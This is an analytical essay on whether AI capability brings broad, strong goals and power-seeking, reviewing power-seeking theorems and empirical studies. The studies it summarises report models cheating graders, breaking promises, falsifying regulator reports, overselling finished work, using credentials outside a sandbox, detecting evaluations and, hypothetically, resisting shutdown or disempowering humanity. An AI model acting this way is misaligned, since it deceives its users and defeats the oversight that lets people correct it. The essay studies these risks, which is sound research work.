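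If AIs really would choose to count sheep because there are many ways to do it, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what AIs would do. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second view, but he points out that anyone who accepts it must give up the argument that most goals oppose shutdown.

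A defender of the theorem could reply that a model should separate only outcomes that matter to plausible goals. This seems reasonable, since few goals depend on which sheep the robot counts, while many depend on what happens in the wider world. But it requires a judgement about what AIs are likely to want, which counting states was meant to avoid. This problem affects Tarsney's argument for survival less, because that argument compares the available lotteries and doesn't count states. If the robot could always enter Dreamland later, it would keep every option Dreamland offers by staying out for now.

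Thorstad's other main objection is that reshuffled goals reveal little about the goal an agent actually has. He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If the values were swapped, the person would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more reshufflings that favour crime, but it wouldn't make the person any more likely to be a criminal. The person's upbringing did not assign values to outcomes at random, and Thorstad expects that the training of a superintelligent AI would not either.

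Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good reward functions, but that it may be hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem is useful against the claim that machines would need a humanlike survival instinct to preserve themselves. It is much weaker as a forecast, because a forecast requires the probability of each goal.

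### From incentives to trained systems

The theorems show that if an agent cares about outcomes far enough ahead, can bring them about and has no other reason to hold back, then keeping its options open serves more of its possible goals than giving them up. The probability that a trained system will act on this incentive depends on how training selects goals, and could be very different from the share of goals that favour keeping options open.

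Suppose ten goals fit an AI's training and nine of them favour avoiding shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the AI has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. If training is a thousand times as likely to produce the goal that accepts shutdown as any one of the others, the chance is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. Training could also make the goals that favour avoiding shutdown more likely, for example by rewarding only agents still running at the end of a task.

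The theorems also mostly leave out aversions to particular acts. Tarsney suggests that if an AI is as likely to be attracted to seeking power for its own sake as to be averse to it, the AI might still be more likely to choose options that give it more power. Developers who try to train this aversion into their systems hope to make aversion more likely than attraction. If they succeed even partly, the assumption of ignorance no longer fits.

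One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings by suggesting some. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict becomes likely when the parties want different things and won't give way, and none of these theorems establishes how often AIs and people would be in that position.

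Tarsney notes that, for anyone worried about catastrophe, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough cause for concern. He thinks it would be most useful to calculate how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and it has much to lose by failing. That calculation would require a well-founded estimate of which goals training produces and how strongly the resulting systems hold them.

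## Does growing capability bring broader and stronger goals?

The power-seeking theorems do not establish which goals training produces. According to several arguments, the answer depends partly on capability, because whatever makes AI systems more capable also makes their goals broader or stronger. If so, developers could not easily build a very capable system with narrow, weakly held goals.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

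In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI's ability to finish long tasks and its tendency to act as if it wants things are more or less the same fact. Large engineering projects run into many unforeseen obstacles. A system that drifted to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense and makes no claim about feelings. He illustrates it with an idea from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

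Soares adds that the AI may not pursue the target its developers trained it to reach. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it did this by making them want things like good meals and admiring friends, and humans later invented birth control. An AI might similarly pursue a mix of things that were correlated with success in training. By the time anyone noticed, it would be very good at getting around obstacles, including people trying to switch it off.

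This argument gives good support to consistency, one kind of goal strength. It also supports some situational breadth, because the goal has to guide the system through circumstances its developers didn't anticipate. It supports outcome breadth only up to the length of the task. An AI that spends three years building a bridge must care at the start about an outcome three years away, but it needn't care about what happens to the bridge in the fourth year, or about any other bridge.

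The argument provides little information about how an AI would weigh its goals against each other. An engineer can work around floods, strikes and bankrupt suppliers for years and still refuse to bribe an inspector. A reviewer of the post made a similar point: an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first whenever the two conflict. The reviewer thought developers might also avoid disaster, at least in principle, by building the AI's wants so that they don't make betrayal attractive in new situations, or by keeping people involved in long projects instead of handing the projects entirely to the AI.

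Another version of the argument holds that to overcome an obstacle unlike any in its training, a system has to choose actions for their consequences, which requires some model of why those consequences follow. Imitation might be enough to pass an exam, but not to do original research. On this view, any system that can do such research must be able to pursue goals, whether its developers used reinforcement learning or only trained it to predict text.

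However, an AI can be able to pursue goals without having one goal all the time. A builder can put up a school for one client and a prison for the next, and lose interest in each once it is paid for. An AI might likewise adopt whatever goal its instructions contain and drop it when the job ends. Defenders of the argument reply that this arrangement is unstable. Someone who abandons their work whenever they see ice cream will notice how little they get done and try to break the habit, and an AI would have the same reason to stop its goals from changing with the context. But this reply assumes that the AI already has some long-term goal that the changes frustrate, and an AI that takes all its goals from instructions may not have one.

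Long tasks may also require less persistence than they seem to. One of Soares's examples is writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. A writer can decide on the ending, write it down, and rely on that note to keep the target fixed while adding hints to each chapter. Software can also keep the target fixed for an AI, much as the harnesses in the *AutoLab* experiments changed how long models kept working.

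### Pressure towards coherence

Coherence arguments generalise from cases like Omohundro's traveller, whose conflicting preferences lead to driving in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. According to these arguments, a system that can change itself will tend to remove such conflicts and become more like an expected-utility maximiser.

Becoming a coherent utility maximiser would increase an AI's situational breadth, because a maximiser applies the same utility function everywhere. It would also increase strength in one respect, because the system would no longer undo its own work. But it wouldn't determine what the system cares about or at what rate it trades one thing for another. A perfectly coherent AI could value honesty far above its assigned task, or care only about what happens this afternoon.

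Grace accepts that the pressure described in coherence arguments is real, but points out that its strength is finite and unknown, as is the degree of goal-directedness that would cause a disaster. Without estimates of both, nobody can tell whether the pressure would make a given system dangerous within a given time. Her tidying machine made of if-then rules would be under no such pressure unless some of its rules led it to reconsider the others.

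Grace also doubts that every attempt at self-correction would help. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such mistakes are less common than changes that help, but she doesn't know.

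Customers also create pressure for more goal-directed systems, because they want AI that can take an objective and work out the steps. But if a near-maximiser with a slightly wrong goal can cause a catastrophe, it should also cause many smaller problems for the people who use it. Grace therefore expects the most profitable systems to fall well short of maximising. She observes that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

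This kind of demand directly affects weight, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes a client's files to finish sooner. But it discourages only the harms that customers notice and bear themselves. Grace thinks the market would still produce more agency than is best for society, since some of the harm would fall on other people.

### How a goal might grow in scale

Ngo's 2020 argument directly addressed outcome breadth. He did not expect developers to train AI on tasks as large or as long as the ones they eventually want done, so training would not select for very large goals. But he thought goals would probably grow anyway, because an agent's goals consist of concepts, and concepts learned in a small setting can apply in a larger one. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes toward simulated objects to their real counterparts. An agent always rewarded in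 training for gathering resources might adopt the goal of having as many as possible. Agents trained to beat one another in a small arena might continue to compete on a much larger scale.

Ngo's main evidence comes from humans. Evolution never significantly favoured humans who cared about events several centuries away, but some people now hope to influence the world over centuries or millennia. He also expected developers to want AIs' goals to broaden in this way, because an AI that ran a company would have to weigh worldwide consequences over years or decades.

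The human example shows that goals can become much broader, but it is weaker evidence about how much weight the broader goals would have. Most people who care about the distant future spend far more of their time and money on their own families. A goal can also keep its original limits when an agent applies it in a new setting. An agent that learned to win the current match might compete in a much bigger arena and still care only about the current match.

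Ngo also argued that agency might not come automatically with intelligence, because training has to select for the abilities that make it up. The human visual system, for example, does sophisticated work without pursuing goals. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa, so AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than AI with deeply rooted desires. He could imagine a system that answers questions no human can but has none of the six traits he associated with agency.

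Developers have since applied much of the selection that Ngo thought was necessary. They use reinforcement learning to train leading models as agents that write software, use tools and work through long assignments. This training selects for planning and flexibility, but it selects much less directly for outcome breadth because the tasks mostly concern results within a single assignment.

### Varied training

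Reinforcement learning on many different tasks could favour strategies that work on all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that every success makes a strategy 1% more common, and that a trick specific to one training environment starts out 1,000 times as common as working out what the grader (the system that scores the model in training) scores highly. If all 1,000 rounds of training take place in that environment and both strategies always succeed, they grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as common.

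If the rounds are divided among 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 10 rounds and becomes about 10% more common. Working out what the grader wants succeeds in every round, so it becomes about 21,000 times as common as it was and ends up about 19 times as common as any one trick.

The post *Physics of RL* analyses a toy mathematical model and reaches the same qualitative conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test the argument about variety, since most discussion of how traits spread during training has been qualitative.

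The argument about variety supports situational breadth. It doesn't imply that the favoured strategy will be harmful, because following instructions would also work everywhere if graders always rewarded it. It also doesn't imply much outcome breadth, because the simplest kind of reward-seeker has no goals beyond the current episode.

### How far does narrow training spread?

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that a small amount of training can broadly change a model's behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues took a model that had behaved well and trained it to write code with security holes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a later experiment, some of the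 same researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

These results concern the situational breadth of a trait, since training on insecure code changed the model's behavior in conversations unrelated to programming. But the model gave up nothing by answering as it did, so the answers aren't evidence that it would sacrifice anything to do harm. Giving bad medical advice also doesn't require a goal about the wider world. The model might have taken on a villain's character without acquiring a harmful goal to work toward. The trait also depended on context, because a model could learn to provide insecure code without becoming generally malicious if users in the training data requested it for a cybersecurity class.

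A study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic in August 2026 found a much narrower effect. They trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, it cheated in dozens of the situations they tested. But where no grading or hacking was involved, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

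Hacker Opus therefore tended to cheat only on graded tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because the limit depends on which tasks the model treats as graded. A company that gave an AI a target and displayed a running score might unintentionally trigger the cheating.

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggests that some bad behaviour spreads and some doesn't because reflexes, such as a habit of writing like clickbait, differ from plans that a model works out over many steps. When he used recent models, he found annoying reflexes everywhere, even after he asked the models to stop, but he did not see the elaborate cheating that the same models were known for on benchmarks. If he is right, the behaviour with the greatest situational breadth involves the least pursuit of a goal. However, this is one user's experience, and elaborate cheating is harder to notice than an irritating style.

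Good behaviour can also spread from one area to another. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which a small share of a model's reinforcement learning was devoted to traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on deception and cheating, and training without any health or science data improved its results on health. The model was also harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful training, which suggests that the traits had become more consistent as well as broader.

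A model that has learned to recognise tests of honesty might improve on many benchmarks without being more honest elsewhere, so the 44 improvements may overstate how far the traits spread. Still, good and bad traits both seem to generalise. Wide generalisation makes a bad trait more dangerous, but it also gives developers a way to instil good traits without covering every case.

### Do more capable models fail more coherently?

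If capability made goals stronger, one might expect the mistakes of more capable models to look increasingly like competent pursuit of the wrong target. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

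error-incoherence = variance / error

A model can become more incoherent in this sense while becoming more consistent in the everyday sense. The figures below are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 30 | 2 |
| Variance | 10 | 6 |
| Total error | 40 | 8 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 75% |

The larger model's answers vary less than the smaller model's, but bias has fallen much faster than variance, so variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error. The critical post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence".

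Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. In every model and task they measured, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

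The effect of model size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions and tended to be higher on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

In a further experiment, where the right target was completely clear, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models finished closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size grew. The models seem to have learned where to go faster than they learned to stay on course. This bears directly on Soares's argument because he expects long tasks to require staying on course.

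The link between reasoning length and incoherence is confounded because models reason for longer about harder questions. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion, and focuses on the sorting of questions by reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

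But confusion might cause long attempts rather than result from them. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also helped, because it cut variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo the first attempt before making the second, but it could check a plan several times before acting.

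The study measures consistency between attempts at tasks with a known right answer. It provides much less evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal. An AI that wanted to avoid replacement might flatter its operator in one run and sabotage a rival's code in the next. Its results on the assigned task would vary, so it might look incoherent even though it was pursuing the same goal both times.

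Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They expect that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models become more capable and other errors disappear. Their conclusion that failures will increasingly resemble industrial accidents is therefore more convincing for well-specified tasks than for tasks that graders judge badly.

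### Learning to please the grader

Graders often reward the wrong thing, and a model may learn to pursue their approval directly. This is hard to detect, because a model that pursues approval behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

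The researchers began with harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party liked, not how AI models responded.

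Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often they used single quotation marks:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers single − rate when the grader prefers double

A positive gap means the model favored the grader's preference over the user's. Reversing both preferences matters because a model with information only about the grader's preference might infer that everyone else shares it, and use single quotation marks to satisfy the user.

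The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model for capability and included no safety training. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and users, between the grader and a fictional EU law, and between pairs that left out the grader. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was large and fairly steady on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on some longer agentic tasks.

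Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

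| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. A similar change appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

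This experiment comes closer to measuring weight than most do, because the model had to give up either the grader's approval or its promise to the supervisor. The result also concerns situational breadth, since the model preferred the grader in many kinds of coding task. It provides no evidence of outcome breadth, because the tests offered the model no reward beyond the task at hand, and the researchers did not investigate whether it wanted approval for its own sake or for some later purpose.

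The result is limited because it comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, though the researchers found that this did not adequately explain the trend.

An outside attempt to reproduce the result on another model has also failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

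The method seems to detect reward-seeking where other evidence suggests it. Redwood Research had separately trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the average grader gap on one style preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. So reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the amount seems to vary greatly with the model and the training.

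The researchers used invented documents because some models recognised the test when a prompt simply stated the grader's preference. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users. Beliefs acquired through training are harder to recognise as a test, but a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted them.

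In everyday use, the motives of current models look less unified than the word "reward-seeker" suggests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that oversell their results, skip the difficult parts of large tasks and claim to have finished. On very hard tasks they sometimes cheat, or use passwords and permissions they shouldn't. The post calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes much of it to a jumble of motives that led to good performance in training, instead of a single coherent goal.

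These models could handle much longer tasks than earlier models, but they often looked for an excuse to stop. This fits poorly with a simple version of the long-task argument, in which persistence grows with ability. It also shows a limit to the market pressure that Grace describes, because customers can't reject a fault they don't notice.

The post also suggests how such motives could gain outcome breadth. If developers reward AIs for results over increasingly long periods, the AIs might learn to care about how their work will look months later. They would then have a reason to tamper in ways that last. Breadth would grow because these periods lengthen, and capability would matter mainly because it makes longer assignments practical.

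### Longer tasks and fewer crossed boundaries

Assignments are getting longer quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

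A time horizon measures a model's capability, including the consistency it needs to finish a task. This differs from the time horizon of a goal, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that completes 27 hours' worth of human work may do it much faster, and may have no goals for anything after it submits the result. The measure also doesn't show what the model would do to succeed. The tasks have checkable answers, so a model can do well on them without having to choose between finishing and respecting a limit.

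Anthropic's sandbox tests present that choice more directly. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often models used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

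The tests measure the weight a model gives its task, meaning how readily it puts the task ahead of a boundary. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it crossed the boundary less than a tenth as often. If greater capability always led a model to give its task more weight relative to its other concerns, Mythos 5.2 should have crossed it more often. But the models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability. Greater capability might still increase crossings while better safety training reduces them by more.

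The newer model may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would, so these suspicions don't prove that it was faking its restraint. But the fall from 39% to 3.1% could combine a real change in what the model will do for its task with a greater ability to tell when it is being tested.

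Even a rate of 3.1% could matter for a widely used agent. If it faced 1,000 comparable opportunities a day and crossed the boundary at the same rate as in the tests, it would do so about 31 times a day. Most of those crossings might be small shortcuts to finish an ordinary job, and the agent would need no goal beyond that job to take them.

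## Where do arguments slide from one property to another?

Writers on both sides of this debate often support a claim about one property and then draw a conclusion that depends on another. The argument is then missing a premise, though its conclusion may still be true. Some of these missing premises are much easier to supply than others.

| Starting point | Conclusion | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
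| An AI is good at many kinds of task | It has large, long-term goals | Capability has become outcome breadth |
| It is goal-directed in some sense | It acts like a utility maximiser | Moderate strength has become extreme strength |
| One of its preferences is not fully satisfied | It wants the whole future | A little outcome breadth has become unlimited |
| Power would be useful to it | It will seek power at catastrophic cost | Usefulness has become strength |
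| Its goals differ slightly from ours | It would hardly mind disempowering us | A small error has become a large difference in weight |
| Most possible goals are dangerous | The goals that training produces are probably dangerous | A count has become a probability |
| It understands morality | It will act morally | Capability has become strength |
| It is inconsistent | It is harmless | Low consistency has become low danger |
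| Today's AIs have modest goals | More capable AIs will too | Capability has grown, and the goals supposedly have not |
| It fails at a task | It does not care about the task | Low capability has become low strength |

People who expect a catastrophe are prone to the first six of these slides, and sceptics to the last four.

### Broad skills and broad goals

The "broadly-scoped goals" of Ngo and colleagues can be broad in the situations they apply to or in the outcomes they concern, but part of the argument holds only for goals that concern broad outcomes. Ngo and colleagues point out that an AI fetching coffee needs to survive only until it has the coffee, while an AI with broadly-scoped goals would have a use for power on much larger scales and for much longer. The claim about power doesn't follow for a goal that merely applies to many tasks.

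Some of their evidence has the same limitation. They point out that models trained on short algorithmic problems can often solve longer ones. A model that learned to add ten-digit numbers and can now add twenty-digit numbers takes more steps, but its task still ends when it has the sum.

Ngo and colleagues suggest two ways goals could gain the missing breadth. One is that training may favour simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". But the simpler goal only lacks a time limit, which is different from being about the whole future. An AI with that goal might just follow each instruction as it arrives. Similarly, someone who always keeps promises doesn't usually make as many as possible, or try to live longer to keep more of them.

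Developers may also train AIs directly on long-term work, such as running large organisations. Companies have clear reasons to do this, and it would give the AIs goals that extend several years ahead. The argument can therefore be repaired, but the repair depends on what developers train AIs to do, because broad competence alone is not enough.

Soares makes a related shift with the word "want", which in his behaviourist sense covers only persistence. He warns that people who try to shut down an AI that wants things will be "just another wrench" in its plans. This warning also depends on weight, because the AI has to put finishing its task above its operators' decision to stop it. A good building contractor is persistent without doing this, working around bad weather and late deliveries but stopping when the client cancels the job.

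Soares's argument also needs the premise that training will fail to make AIs treat cancellation differently from other obstacles. His view that training leaves an AI with a tangle of unintended goals would support that premise, but an AI's skill at long tasks is not enough to establish it.

### Grace's weak pseudo-agents

Grace finds a slide in the first step of the basic case, which says that superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed. Writers support this step by appealing to economic demand, the effects of training and coherence arguments. She suspects that these may favour different kinds of goal-directedness, and perhaps not the kind that would give an AI a zealous drive to control the universe.

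For many goals, maximising a utility function would produce such a drive. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with a world of red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals.

No physical system can maximise utility perfectly, because the calculations are intractable. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems, including humans, that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers. "Weak pseudo-agents", such as her tidying machine made of if-then rules, greatly raise the chance of some result but act even less like maximisers than humans do. For example, they might not look for new ways to achieve the result or try to make themselves pursue it more consistently.

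Grace expects economic demand to favour systems well short of maximising. In 2022 she guessed that training most naturally produces something closer to the tidying machine than to a maximiser, though she said she did not know. Coherence arguments support maximisation most directly, but they would put no pressure on the tidying machine. If each argument favours a different kind of system, the three together don't make a maximiser much more likely.

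Grace describes a future in which this gap matters. One AI tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible, and another tries to help the Democratic Party win an election. The Walmart AI plans and forecasts like a clever manager, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. It is highly capable and its goal guides much of its work, but there are many effective steps it would never take.

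In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that Grace's distinction matters less as objectives get harder. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever happens inside it. They agree that a weak pseudo-agent could safely drive a car. But if humanity as a whole cannot currently achieve something, a system that reliably achieves it must find new routes, almost by definition. They expect most of those routes to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

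They also expect demand for AIs that can achieve harder and harder objectives. For example, if one party has an AI that is very good at placing election advertisements, the other party needs one that can beat it.

This is a good reply to the idea that reflexes alone could do the hardest work, but it also slides from new methods to dangerous ones. A mathematical proof can be extremely strange without taking anything from anyone. Jenner and Treutlein accept that AIs should be able to reach difficult objectives without harmful side effects, but say that nobody yet knows how to build AIs that do so. Their argument depends on this second claim, and they admit that they rely on intuition to judge when an objective becomes difficult enough to be catastrophic. Grace's gap is therefore serious for work that people can already do, but smaller for work that no human organisation can manage.

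### One unsatisfied preference

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many preferences will probably never have enough. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people with plenty of oxygen don't stockpile it. People's desire to improve the world is much harder to satisfy. An AI with both satiable and insatiable preferences is insatiable overall, so a single preference that is "not-perfectly-satisfied" would be enough to make it want all the universe's remaining resources.

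The addition is correct, but resources can't help with some unsatisfied preferences. For example, someone may wish they had said goodbye to their grandfather, and more resources wouldn't help them satisfy that wish.

Even when more resources would help an AI, its other preferences affect whether it tries to get them. Suppose an AI gets 100 points from the output of one power station, and a thousandth of a point for every star system it controls. It would always like another star system. But if it also loses 1 point whenever it takes something that belongs to someone else, it will leave inhabited systems alone. And if expanding carries a 1% risk of losing the power station, the expected loss is 1 point, as much as it would gain from 1,000 star systems.

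Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard to satisfy. This seems right. With 20 unrelated preferences, each with a 10% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable preference is about 88%. But if each preference also had a 10% chance of giving the AI some reason to leave people alone, the chance of at least one such reason would be the same. What the AI did would then depend on how much weight each preference had. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would probably be bad for us, but this is a further premise.

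They compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone hates them. People destroy the forests because enough of them care more about getting land and wood than about chimpanzees. Similarly, a superintelligence would have to give up something, though fairly little, to leave humanity alone, so it would need a reason to do so.

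The slide can be repaired if more resources always help, taking them requires almost no effort, and nothing else the AI values gives it a reason not to take them. A superintelligence with complicated goals could easily meet the first two conditions, but it is much harder to show that it would meet the third.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a companion piece from *If Anyone Builds It*, moves from capability to goal strength. It argues that a smarter agent can achieve more with the same effort, and that a very lazy person might build a hard-working servant. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they might ask a friendly genie to wipe out malaria.

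These examples show that a weak goal can have huge effects when acting on it is easy, but not that the goal gets stronger. The genie also lists every side effect in advance, so nobody has to harm anyone to get their wish. Yudkowsky and Soares say such analogies simplify a deeper reason, which is that "push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They therefore expect training for laziness to produce only a superficial fix. This premise would repair the slide, but it is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, and the piece offers no experiment to support it.

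### Is useful power worth any price?

Bostrom's standard statement of instrumental convergence begins with what would help an agent and ends with what many agents will probably do. Thorstad splits it into two claims, and adds a third that the case for catastrophe requires:

- **Goal Realization.** Several things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
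- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit requires a premise about goal strength. Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, while Goal Pursuit concerns whole agents, which usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

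Getting to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires much more. Most people seek some money, but far fewer would seek great power at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

The power-seeking theorems don't close this gap. Tarsney concedes that convergence "might turn out to have limited predictive utility" when an observer knows little about an agent's final goals.

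The step from usefulness to pursuit is fairly easy to repair. If an AI notices that extra computing power would help, can easily get it and has no objection to doing so, it will probably try to get it. The step to catastrophic pursuit also requires the gain from controlling humanity to outweigh the AI's inhibitions and the risk of failure. An overwhelmingly capable AI might need only a slight preference for power, but for weaker systems this requirement leaves a serious gap in the argument.

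Thorstad asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs in two respects. First, he says that AIs would have to be "utterly unconcerned with the consequences" to accept the disempowerment of humanity. But an AI could be quite concerned and still think the power was worth it, as a general may regret the deaths an attack will cause and order it anyway. Second, Thorstad's third claim covers a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith argues only that some misaligned systems will seek power. One system could be enough if it were powerful enough. The claim needed is therefore narrower, but not much easier to establish, because someone would still have to show what that system wants.

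### How small is a small misalignment?

Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. Redwood Research likewise holds that unintended preferences aren't intrinsically dangerous if they are easy to satisfy. An argument that misalignment leads to human disempowerment therefore needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, and Thorstad suggests two.

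He calls one "catastrophic underweighting", where the AI treats some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than they are. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for every patient it cures and should count disempowering humanity as a loss of 10 billion points. If it counts this as a loss of only 1,000, it would disempower everyone to cure 1,001 more patients.

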